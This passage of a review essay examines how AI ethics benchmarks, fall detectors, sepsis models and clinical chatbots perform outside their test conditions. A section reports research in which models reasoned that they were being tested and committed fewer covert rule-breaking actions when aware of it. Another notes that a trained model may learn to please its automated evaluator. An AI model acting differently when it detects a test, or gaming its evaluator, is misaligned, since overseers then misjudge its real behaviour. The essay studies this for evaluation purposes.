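All these items state the facts that matter and little else. Snoswell and colleagues, who presented their paper at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, found the same in nearly all of the 69 studies of language models' ethics that they surveyed. They counted 66 studies that used fixed sets of cases and 52 that compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer. Only one required models to pick out the relevant facts from raw information, and only three tested whether models could tell that they needed more information. In their view, researchers who select the facts in advance do 99% of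 the work for the model and then test it on the last 1%. They recommend unfiltered material, such as the complete record of an AI agent's actions or long recordings that haven't been trimmed to the decisive moment. For the ward camera, that would mean a whole night's footage instead of a two-second clip of a fall.

The 99% is a figure of speech, but an earlier experiment by the same research group gives some idea of the real effect. Kilov and colleagues first gave 12 published scenarios to six models and to members of the public, and asked them to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs. On all five tasks, each model did at least as well as the humans.

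For the second experiment, the researchers prepared 12 unpublished scenarios that contained irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words. They also added answers from professional philosophers. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than the public at identifying the relevant features.

The size of the drop is easier to judge as a rate of wins. Kilov and colleagues report a coefficient $\beta$ for each model, and the probability that a judge prefers the model's answer to the human one is

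$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta}}$$

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, $\beta$ was 0.14 on the published scenarios and −0.35 on the new ones, which means its answers would beat the human ones about 53% of the time on the published scenarios and 41% on the new ones. That 41% was the lowest of any model. The other two models that fell behind, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, would win about 45% and 47% of the time. The best evidence that models struggle to find the relevant facts therefore shows a moderate disadvantage.

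The researchers also compared the best of several human answers to each scenario with each model's first answer. This made the comparison harder for the models in both experiments, so it does not explain why they did worse in the second. The irrelevant details may not explain it either, because the new scenarios also had different stories and plainer language, the models could not have seen them in training, and most of the judges lived in Britain instead of North America. To isolate the effect of the details, researchers would have to compare versions of the same scenario with and without them.

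The philosophers did no better than the public on any of the five tasks. Perhaps training in moral philosophy doesn't help with everyday dilemmas, or perhaps lay judges can't tell when it does. If the judges can't tell, they may have misjudged some of the models' answers too.

Experiments that change items can also test the reasons a model gives. Of the 69 studies in the survey, 33 asked models to justify their verdicts, but none checked whether the stated reasons had produced those verdicts. Suppose a model approves of the nurse with bare hands and gives the patient's choking as the reason. Testers can remove the choking from the item and keep everything else the same. If the model still approves, its verdict did not depend on the emergency.

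### Small changes in wording

Even the labels of the answer options can affect a model's choices. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, used 50,000 scenarios in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must kill one of two groups. They first repeated an earlier study of LLaMa2-7B-chat, a small language model, and got nearly the same results. For instance, the model seemed to prefer saving larger groups and people of higher status. Then they changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". The model now almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and its apparent moral preferences almost entirely reversed.

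A model's preference for an answer letter can look like a moral preference if the options are unbalanced. If, hypothetically, option (B) saved the younger group in 60% of the scenarios, a model that always answered (B) would save the young more often than the old, and an analyst might conclude that it values youth. Oh and Demberg found such imbalances in the earlier study's scenarios. After they balanced the scenarios, some models no longer showed significant preferences on several of the dimensions.

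But accuracy stayed high in scenarios without a moral conflict, whatever the wording, so a benchmark of only clear cases would have missed the problem. LLaMa2 dates from 2023, and current models may be much less sensitive to labels. Testers can easily check this by asking every question twice, with the options swapped the second time, and counting only the verdicts that stay the same.

### Changing the policy instead of the case

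A health agency is more likely to rewrite a chatbot's instructions than to relabel its options. In *MedConstBench*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave ten open-weight models the same 400 clinical dilemmas under four sets of instructions. One set contained no ethical policy, one drew on the American Medical Association's principles, one on the World Health Organization's guidance on AI for health, and one was a short prompt based on "first, do no harm". The other nine models scored each answer from 0 to 2 on each of the four principles of medical ethics.

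The WHO policy produced the best overall score for eight of the ten models, but it lowered Llama-3-8B's from 1.57 to 1.25. The policy stresses patients' autonomy, yet this model's score for autonomy fell from 1.52 to 1.26. On a second set of 400 public ethics questions, the same policy raised the model's overall score slightly, from 1.70 to 1.72, so an agency that tested its new instructions only on that set would have missed the drop on the first.

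These scores measure how well an answer covers the four principles, not whether a model follows a specific new rule, such as permission to touch intact skin with bare hands. To test whether it does, testers would have to reverse the rule in the instructions and check that the verdicts reverse on exactly the cases it covers.

### Training with the benchmark's own feedback

Developers who train a model to do better on ethical questions need to show that the improvement extends to cases unlike those in training. In *A Human-Centric Pipeline for Aligning Large Language Models with Chinese Medical Ethics*, Jin, Ying and colleagues (2026) tried this with a small model of 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Their benchmark, MedES, draws on 1,278 rules from 260 Chinese laws, guidelines and other sources. It covers 12 areas, including organ transplantation and the allocation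 of public health resources.

A separate language model, the evaluator, gives each open answer six marks. Two are for risk (false or unlawful content, and unsafe advice) and four are for quality (identifying the ethical issue, citing norms, giving practical advice and showing empathy). To train the small model, Jin and colleagues collected answers from a model with 671 billion parameters and kept only those with perfect marks. After each round of training, they tested the small model on the benchmark and generated more training data for the areas where it did badly.

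| | Small model before training | Small model after five rounds | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open answers marked as risky | 16.2% | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| Quality of the other answers, from 0 to 1 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Correct answers on ethical and legal rules | 26.8% | 43.1% | 60.2% |
| Correct answers on drug safety | 34.7% | 52.8% | 88.4% |

The share of risky answers, which is a violation rate, fell by four fifths. After training, the small model also had a higher quality score than the large model that supplied its training answers. This is possible because the small model was trained only on answers that the evaluator rated highly. It may have become better at medical ethics, or better at writing answers that the evaluator rates highly.

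Results on the factual questions, which have fixed answers and do not need the evaluator, suggest that much of the gain was of the latter sort. An average quality score of 0.99 across four marks means that the trained model cited norms in at least 97% of its risk-free answers. Yet it got more than half of the questions about those norms wrong. Some of the citations may therefore be wrong, and a lawyer could check a sample of them. Problems with the answer format may have lowered some factual scores, since one medical model in the comparison got only 3.6% right.

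The evaluator's mistakes matter when violation rates are this low. It agreed with human labels on 97% to 100% of answers, depending on the mark, and an error of 3% on a single mark is about as large as the violation rate it was measuring. Jin and colleagues call the six people who supplied the labels experts, but in their ethics statement they describe the six as undergraduates aged 18 to 20 with training in medicine and ethics.

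The benchmark's results guided every round of training, so the final score is not an independent test. For a better test, the researchers could have left one of the 12 areas, such as public health resources, out of both the training and the feedback, and tested the model on it once at the end.

### Moral decisions in unseen scenarios

An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, used separate training and test scenarios to find out whether a model trained to follow one moral theory would apply it to new dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled each dilemma with the action that each of three theories supports: utilitarianism (produce the most good), deontology (fulfil one's duties) and virtue ethics (act as a good person would). The researchers then selected 171 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed, trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 119 of them and tested the copies on 50 others. During training,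 a copy earned 3 points for choosing the action that fitted its theory and up to 2 more for using words from a list associated with that theory.

Training on utilitarianism raised the model's alignment with that theory from 0.207 to 0.964 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on deontology raised its alignment from 0.207 to 0.657, and training on virtue ethics produced no improvement. The test prompt did not mention any theory, so the copy trained on utilitarianism had learned something it could apply to dilemmas it had not seen. This is better evidence of transfer than a rising score on a benchmark that also guides the training.

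This is still evidence about generalisation to dilemmas similar to those used in training. The test was in-distribution in the sense used here, because all the dilemmas came from one dataset and one model labelled them all. An and Du call it out-of-distribution because no test dilemma appeared in training. They also report the best score that each copy reached on the test dilemmas at any point in training. The deontological copy peaked halfway through and then got worse, so its score of 0.657 is partly the result of picking the point where it did best.

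The scale also exaggerates differences. It passes each theory's raw score through a softmax, which stretches small gaps when its temperature setting is low. At a temperature of 0.1, for example, the utilitarian copy would reach 0.964 if its raw score for utilitarianism were only about 0.4 above its scores for the other theories. A score of 0.964 therefore does not mean that the copy chose the utilitarian action in 96% of the dilemmas.

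A high score also doesn't mean that the model acts well, because a model can be taught the wrong thing and apply it reliably to new cases. In one dilemma, a soldier can kill a wounded enemy who is unable to fight but will soon recover. Killing him is labelled the utilitarian choice. Many utilitarians would reject that label, and the laws of war forbid the killing.

### When a model recognises a test

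In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, ran a much wider test of transfer. They trained models to reason, before acting, about written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. They then ran 26 tests that differed substantially from the training tasks. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's model o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. None of these tests was about public health, but the result shows that training can reduce rule-breaking well beyond the cases it used.

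The models' written reasoning sometimes included statements that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. The researchers could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

Recognition weakens any violation rate, because the rate then describes how a model behaves when it detects a test. Let $a$ be the share of test items that a model recognises, $v_r$ its violation rate on those items and $v_u$ its rate on the rest. The test measures

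$$v=a\,v_r+(1-a)\,v_u$$

but people who use the model in earnest will mostly experience $v_u$. Suppose the model recognises 80% of the items and never breaks a rule on them (both assumptions are invented). A measured rate of 0.4% would then correspond to a rate of 2% in use. If it recognised 95% of the items, the rate in use would be 8%.

Recognised test items also weaken the evidence from a test with no violations. If a model recognises 360 of 400 items as test items, only the other 40 are informative about its ordinary behaviour, and the upper bound on its violation rate rises from 0.75% to about 7%. Testers rarely know how many items a model recognised. They can count how often its written reasoning mentions a test, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

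Many ethics questions would be easy to recognise as tests. Sorin and colleagues began their prompts with "This is an ethical dilemma" and required a yes or no answer. An and Du's instructions also say that the question is a moral dilemma. A parent asking a chatbot whether to skip a child's vaccination would not label the question this way. Even without any intention to deceive, a model may have learned to be careful with text that looks like an exam question, and the effect on the violation rate would be the same. A simple fall detector probably does not have this problem.

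### People are swayed by framing too

A defender of the models can point out that people do no better, and that if sensitivity to wording proved an inability to reason about ethics, hardly anyone could do it. According to Mount Sinai, the study of altered ethics cases was inspired by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. In a well-known 1981 experiment about a public health decision, Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. The programme that would save 200 people for certain was chosen by 72% when the descriptions mentioned lives saved, but by only 22% when they mentioned deaths.

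This is a good reply to anyone who demands perfect consistency. It also shows why researchers should give altered items to people as well as models. Kilov and colleagues made this comparison and found a modest gap.

The reply is weaker for changes that people would ignore. "Lives saved" and "deaths" at least draw attention to different aspects of the outcome, but nobody's view of whom a car should spare ought to depend on whether the options are labelled with numbers or letters. Oh and Demberg cite research on survey questions in which typing errors and similar alterations, which people are known to cope with, significantly changed language models' answers. Testers who know only which wordings mislead people will therefore miss some that change models' answers.

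Most importantly, the comparison with people does not justify inferring from test scores that a model's ethical reasoning generalises. If a new wording can change a verdict, a score obtained with one wording is a poor guide to the others, for people and models alike. Health services do not rely on such a score alone for their staff, but also have references, supervised practice and colleagues who notice mistakes.

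## Tests on data from new places and real events

Moving a model to another building changes the rooms, people, cameras and routines all at once, including features that nobody thought to vary, whereas rewording a test item changes one thing at a time. The norm "alert a nurse to every fall" is useless on a new ward unless the model analysing the camera footage still recognises falls there. Researchers can check this by testing the model on recordings from other places.

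### Staged, synthetic and real falls

Schneider, Marinov and colleagues (2025), in *OmniFall*, built a benchmark to find out whether fall detectors work outside the datasets they come from. It has three parts:

- Staged: eight older datasets in which 101 healthy people fell on request, as in NTU RGB+D. They contain about 14 hours of video, not counting extra camera angles.
- Synthetic: 12,000 five-second clips that a video generator produced from written descriptions. The descriptions varied the person's age, ethnicity and build, the surroundings and the cause of the fall.
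- In the wild: 818 web videos of genuine accidents, 2.65 hours in total, which the researchers used almost entirely for testing.

The researchers labelled every frame with one of 16 classes. Medical professionals had told them that a system must distinguish "fall", the descent, from "fallen", the state of someone on the floor afterwards. A monitor that misses the descent can still call for help if it detects that someone has fallen.

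Their main measure is the F1 score:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of falls that the model detects, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of missed falls. The hospital camera in the first example detected 32 of 40 falls and raised 8 false alarms, so its F1 is 64/80, or 80%, although its accuracy was 92%. F1 does not count clips in which the model correctly detects no fall, so a monitor that never raises an alarm scores zero, however high its accuracy.

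Schneider and colleagues trained a separate copy of one video model on each of seven of the staged datasets. They tested each copy on people from its own dataset who were not in the training clips, and then on the real accidents. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

| Training dataset | Fall: own test | Fall: real accidents | Fallen: own test | Fallen: real accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le2i | 100 | 58.8 | 97.7 | 33.1 |
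| EDF | 100 | 24.8 | 78.8 | 21.0 |
| OCCU | 94.1 | 14.5 | 100 | 2.7 |
| CMDFall | 93.0 | 52.3 | 90.9 | 16.6 |
| CaucaFall | 90.0 | 13.8 | 100 | 16.2 |
| GMDCSA24 | 74.3 | 47.0 | 86.7 | 17.7 |
| UP-Fall | 72.9 | 16.9 | 57.1 | 3.2 |

CMDFall is the largest of these datasets, with 50 people. The model trained on it detected 51% of the real falls but only 10% of the cases in which someone was still on the floor.

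Chance cannot explain drops of this size. The published percentages imply that the Le2i test contained about 22 falls, all by two people. By the calculation for tests without errors, a perfect score on 22 falls is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 13%, but the model missed 43% of the real accidents.

The scores on the models' own tests were also a poor guide to which model would transfer. The models tested on Le2i and EDF both had perfect scores for falls, but on real accidents one scored more than twice as high as the other. The Le2i and EDF tests differ in difficulty, so the result does not contradict the straight lines that Miller and colleagues found when they gave many models the same test. But a hospital comparing published fall detectors usually has only scores from different datasets.

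Test results also depend on how researchers split a single dataset. *Unsupervised Keypoints for Real-Time Fall Detection* (Haque, Kosinski and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of reducing a video to a few moving points on the body. The two methods did about equally well on a random split of the clips. But when something hid part of the body, the method that looks for anatomical joints missed about half of the falls, while the other still detected most of them. A random split alone would not have shown this difference, which matters in any room where a bed can hide part of a person from the camera.

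Web videos are an imperfect substitute for footage from a ward. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that the videos contain too many spectacular falls, such as falls from heights or during sport, and too few of the ordinary stumbles that are most common in the care of older people. Many were filmed outdoors or with a moving camera, so performance may drop less with a fixed indoor camera. But the researchers chose clips in which the fall was clearly visible, and a fall behind a curtain at night would be harder to detect.

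### How far more varied training data repaired the loss

Schneider and colleagues then trained the model on broader collections and tested it on the real accidents again.

| Training data | Fall F1 | Fallen F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CMDFall alone | 52.3 | 16.6 |
| All eight staged datasets | 61.2 | 39.4 |
| Synthetic clips alone | 64.2 | 42.3 |
| Staged and synthetic | 65.6 | 41.0 |
| Staged, synthetic and some real accidents | 76.0 | 53.6 |

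The model trained on CMDFall scored 40.7 points lower on the real accidents than on its own test. Training on all the staged and synthetic data combined recovered 13.3 of those points, about a third. Adding the real accidents set aside for training, only about 80 videos, recovered another 10.4. Because those videos came from the same source as the test, the final score doesn't measure transfer to an unfamiliar source.

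The synthetic clips prepared the model better than staged recordings of real people. Actors in staged datasets usually get up straight away, whereas the researchers asked the generator for people who stay on the floor. The synthetic clips also include many outdoor scenes, as the accident videos do. In the terms of Ben-David and colleagues' bound, the synthetic clips probably reduced the distance between the old and new settings.

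Schneider and colleagues conclude that variety in the training data matters more than quantity. Their comparison with CMDFall supports this, because the pooled datasets contain only about a quarter more footage than CMDFall, counting every camera angle. The comparison with Le2i supports it less, because that small dataset alone gave a fall score of 58.8, only 2.4 points below the score from all eight datasets together.

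Even this small advantage is doubtful. The published error rates imply that falls made up about 12% of the test clips for Le2i, but about 23% for CMDFall and the pooled data. F1 rises with the share of falls even if error rates stay the same. With the higher share, Le2i's model would score about 65 for falls and 40 for the fallen state (calculated here from its error rates), at least as high as the scores for the pooled data. Pooling is still the safer choice, because no one could have predicted from the original scores that Le2i would transfer well and EDF badly.

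Larger, more general models did not solve the problem either. The researchers showed the accident videos to two language models that accept video, each about 90 times the size of the trained model, without training them on falls. They scored 67.8 and 68.0 on falls, slightly better than the model trained on staged and synthetic clips, but only 29.2 and 31.0 on the fallen state. On one staged dataset, they labelled at least 95% of fallen people as merely lying down. A monitor that made this error would break the norm about helping fallen people while reporting that nothing in the scene required help.

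### From the laboratory to an occupied home

Every accident video in OmniFall contains a fall, so the benchmark cannot be used to measure how often a monitor would disturb people on a day when nobody falls. Junca and Junca (2026) measured this in *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, using thermal cameras, which show a body's warmth and posture but not the face. The laboratory data came from a public dataset in which six adults staged falls in one room, and the home data were recorded over eight days in September 2026 in a bedroom in daily use. In 76 hours of ordinary life in that bedroom, a trigger based on sound and movement flagged 395 clips for review.

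The researchers compared a classifier trained on recordings from four of the six laboratory volunteers, a hand-written rule that looks for a rapid descent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose Google model that was not trained on these recordings. The laboratory figures are for the two volunteers left out of the classifier's training.

| Detector | Laboratory falls detected | Laboratory clips without a fall that raised an alarm | False alarms per day at home | Visible staged falls detected at home |
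|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 100% | 1.1% | 14.2 | 6 of 9 |
| Hand-written rule | 94% | 1.1% | 23.9 | 7 of 9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69% | 0% | 0 | 4 of 9 |

Based on the laboratory results alone, the trained classifier would be the best choice. At home, it raised false alarms in 45 of the 395 clips of ordinary life (11.4%), about ten times its laboratory rate. The rarity of falls cannot explain this increase, because both rates are calculated only from clips without a fall. The increase may be partly because the trigger selected active moments, which are harder to judge than a volunteer standing still.

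Gemini raised no false alarms, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.2 per day. Its detection rate at home is much less certain because it detected four of nine falls, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 79%.

Many of Gemini's misses were caused by one sentence in its instructions, which stated that a person who goes out of view, for instance behind furniture, has not fallen. Junca and Junca had written it for a camera that stood behind a bed, where the model had been reporting falls that were not visible. In the laboratory, and at home when the camera stood elsewhere, the model also applied it to people lying at the edge of the picture. Without that sentence, Gemini detected 83% of the laboratory falls instead of 69%, and all nine visible falls at home. It still raised no false alarms in a sample of 73 clips of ordinary life, but it misclassified both deliberate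 lie-downs as falls.

This matters for norms as well as cameras. A hospital that writes a rule for one ward may unknowingly base it on that ward's layout. The model can then follow the rule exactly on another ward and still leave a fallen patient on the floor.

Updating the model can also change the results. With identical instructions, Gemini 3.5 Flash detected 86% of the laboratory falls, version 3.7 detected 80% and version 3.8 detected 69%. A service that automatically switches to the newest version would have detected fewer falls, even with the same camera, room and rules.

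Gemini also raised no alarm in any of the 22 clips that began with a person already on the floor after a fall. After one of those falls, the simulated wait for help lasted about 20 minutes. Raising no alarm was consistent with the model's instructions, which covered only a collapse, but for a person who cannot get up, the wait is often the greatest danger.

Junca and Junca stress that all the falls were staged, by adults much younger than the people such a monitor is meant for. The home data therefore show how the detectors respond to everyday life, but not to real falls. The study covers only one room, and Junca and Junca founded the company that is developing the monitor. They also classed one afternoon as a test session and excluded it after seeing that the model had reported a fall during it. Including that afternoon would give one false alarm in 80 hours, which would hardly change the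 comparison.

For evidence from real falls, they cite an earlier test of 13 published algorithms for body-worn sensors. The algorithms detected 57% of 29 real falls on average, and they raised between 3 and 85 false alarms per day. The test provides little evidence about current cameras, but its results are consistent with those from the accident videos.

### Video from working hospitals

Hospitals can avoid staging by recording staff and patients during normal care. A Stanford project trained a vision system on more than 140,000 hours of video from 16 sensors in eight intensive care rooms. The system distinguishes 40 kinds of clinical activity and 55 kinds of object. Its sensitivity was between 75% and 81%, and its average precision (the share of detections that are correct, averaged over stricter and looser settings) was between 64% and 73%.

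These averages are lower than the 87.88% accuracy that Qi and Zhao report for their intensive care clips, but the measures and tasks differ too much to rank the results. The Stanford system recognised large, common objects well but had trouble with small ones such as oral swabs. For activities of daily living, average precision ranged from 23% to 95%. Hygiene norms often depend on small objects, so a good average could hide failures on the items that matter for those norms.

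All the video came from one medical centre. The results show that a model can learn from real care, but not that the same model would work in another hospital. The model's developers say that a system fit for clinical use will need more data, ideally from several locations.

*Hand-Washing Video Dataset Annotated According to the World Health Organization's Hand-Washing Guidelines* (Lulla, Rutkovskis and colleagues, 2021) also uses real recordings, but covers a single hygiene norm. It contains 3,185 filmed episodes of hospital staff washing their hands at work. A classifier trained on these videos identified the prescribed hand movements with 75% accuracy. These staff, too, all worked at one hospital.

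### Prediction models at new hospitals

How well a model transfers between hospitals is easier to study when the model predicts illness from patient records, because many hospitals run the same commercial software. The best-known failure is a model that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic record systems, developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals used it, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

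In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is chance, but at Michigan it was 0.63. At the study's alarm threshold, the model identified only a third of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alarms were for patients who had sepsis.

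The gap came partly from a change in how sepsis was defined, as well as from the change of hospital and patients. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, a definition they considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Ethics scores can also fall because the cases or the definition of a correct answer changed, and a single new score does not separate these two effects.

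Not all of Epic's models failed this way. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 studies covering more than 2.3 million patients.

| What the model predicts | AUC reported by Epic | AUC in external studies | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |
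| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Death, to plan end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |

On average, the deterioration model performed almost as well as previously reported. But its AUC was 0.85 at one hospital and 0.63 in a group of 500 patients with COVID-19, so a new hospital can't use the average to predict how well the model will work there. The first sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in a single study.

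Epic has since replaced the sepsis model, and the new version did much better. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 in Michigan to 0.92, and only the Michigan figure was below the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported.

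This is good evidence that performance can hold at new sites, but every health system had first adjusted the model to its own past patients, and Wong and colleagues say they cannot judge how it would do without that step. The health systems also needed different alarm thresholds. To catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the study, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare needed one of 37, so Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used Emory's threshold.

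Even with local thresholds, only 13% to 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. The 60% figure also leaves out patients who developed sepsis before the model had the blood test result it needs for a reliable early score. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model warned of only about 42% of the total.

Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke Health, also kept its performance in another health system, Summa Health. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports AUCs between 0.906 and 0.960 across about 205,000 emergency department visits at four sites. Because sepsis is rare, average precision was still only 0.18 to 0.25, so most alarms would be false at many thresholds.

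Medical models are not routinely tested in these ways. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026) reviewed 75 studies of models for sepsis in intensive care. Of these, 27 reported an external validation and only three had prospective evidence. Developers of ethical monitoring systems therefore have good examples to follow, but they cannot assume that a published medical model has passed such tests.

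### Recognising a case and judging it

A model that does not recognise a fall cannot respond to it for the right reason. If a monitor recognises a share $s$ of fallen people and responds well to a share $r$ of those it recognises, the share of all fallen people who get a good response for the right reason is $s\times r$. For the model trained on CMDFall, $s$ was 10% on real accidents, so even a flawless set of norms could not have raised $s\times r$ above 10%.

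The tests in this section measure $s$ but not $r$. For example, a resident with dementia may often sit down on the floor and become frightened when staff rush in. Even if a monitor recognises every episode, someone must still weigh the risk of an injury against the distress of another false emergency. Recordings from a hundred new care homes would show whether the monitor detects the resident on the floor, but they would test that judgement only if the testers had also asked what the right response was.

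Advice systems depend on a similar skill, picking out relevant facts, which Kilov and colleagues tested. A chatbot that finds every relevant fact can still give one of them far too much weight.

Even if Epic's model predicted missed appointments perfectly at every clinic, its AUC would be the same whether a clinic used the predictions to help patients or in ways that harmed them. One clinic could offer transport to the patients most likely to miss a visit. Another could double-book their slots, so that people who struggle to get to the clinic also wait longest when they arrive.

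## Studies with people and in live health services

Researchers have to study people using the model to learn what staff will do with its output and what then happens to patients, because a test of the model alone cannot show either. Such studies can also expose problems that no dataset contains, such as patients leaving out the symptom that matters, or staff ignoring good advice or following bad advice. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) points out that medical benchmarks supply complete histories and patient-actors who disclose everything, while a real patient may be scared and unable to explain what is wrong.

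One weakness of these studies is that people may behave differently because they know someone is studying them, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect.

### Members of the public using chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine they had fallen ill at home. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. For each, they chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the best course for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

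The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later had another language model play the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
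|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot chose the best course of action about as often as the control group, but they were less likely to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

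Information was lost both during the conversations and afterwards. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, roughly 26 percentage points less often than when they had the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that 16 began with a message containing only part of the necessary information. Participants then named a relevant condition in their final answers at least 34 points less often than the models had mentioned one. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and people were barely better than chance at picking out the right ones.

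The first column of the table probably exaggerates the gap between models and people. The scoring did not penalise wrong guesses, so a model that lists many conditions has an advantage over a person who lists one or two. The second column does not have this problem, because everyone had to choose a single course of action. The gap in that column is about 12 points.

Small differences in wording changed the model's advice here too. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages. The model told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

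Tests without human participants did not predict these results. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the relevant medical exam questions correctly, while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave the right answer. Simulated patients did better than real people and varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the best course of action either in all ten runs or in none. How well they named the conditions in a scenario was unrelated to how well real people did. This is a reason for caution about Wang and colleagues' violation rates for mental health advice, because a language model also played the client in that study.

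The participants were not ill, and they used models from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using those models will do better. A model that reliably asked for missing facts might close much of the gap.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) studied patients in the United States who were preparing for real appointments with a clinician, rather than people imagining an illness. Between November 2025 and May 2026, it compared two structured chatbots with a minimally prompted one. All three groups used a language model, so the comparison can show which design helps more, but not whether patients are better off with a chatbot than without one.

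### Fewer errors in Kenyan clinics

Results were more favourable when trained staff used the model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a year's internship, provide most of the care there. GPT-4o checks clinicians' notes in the background as they write and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red signal before they continue, but they make the final decision.

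From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although the visits in its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult.

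These percentages are relative reductions. The paper also reports that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, or about 7 per 100. Together, these figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 55% to about 48%. This is a useful improvement, but by the raters' standard, nearly half the visits still contained a treatment error.

OpenAI made the model, funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the notes. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much this could have influenced the result. The raters saw only the notes, which is a bigger concern. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some visits may have looked better without any change in the care. When GPT-4.1 rated the visits instead, its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, considerably larger than the reduction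 in the physicians' ratings.

In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients responded to the calls.

Penda also had to run a campaign to get clinicians to use the tool. In the first month, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the alerts than among those who could not. Penda then arranged coaching from colleagues and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers, and the share fell substantially. A clinic that installs the same software without a similar effort may get a smaller benefit.

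The rate is also a flawed measure of good care, because the model that raised the alert also judged whether the clinician had resolved it. A clinician could therefore improve their ranking by agreeing with the model when it was wrong.

### No clear change in patients' recovery

A second trial at Penda, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, examined patient outcomes. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. According to ReachMD, a medical news service, the Gates Foundation funded the trial and the health organisation PATH sponsored it. Several Penda employees co-wrote the paper.

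The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher).

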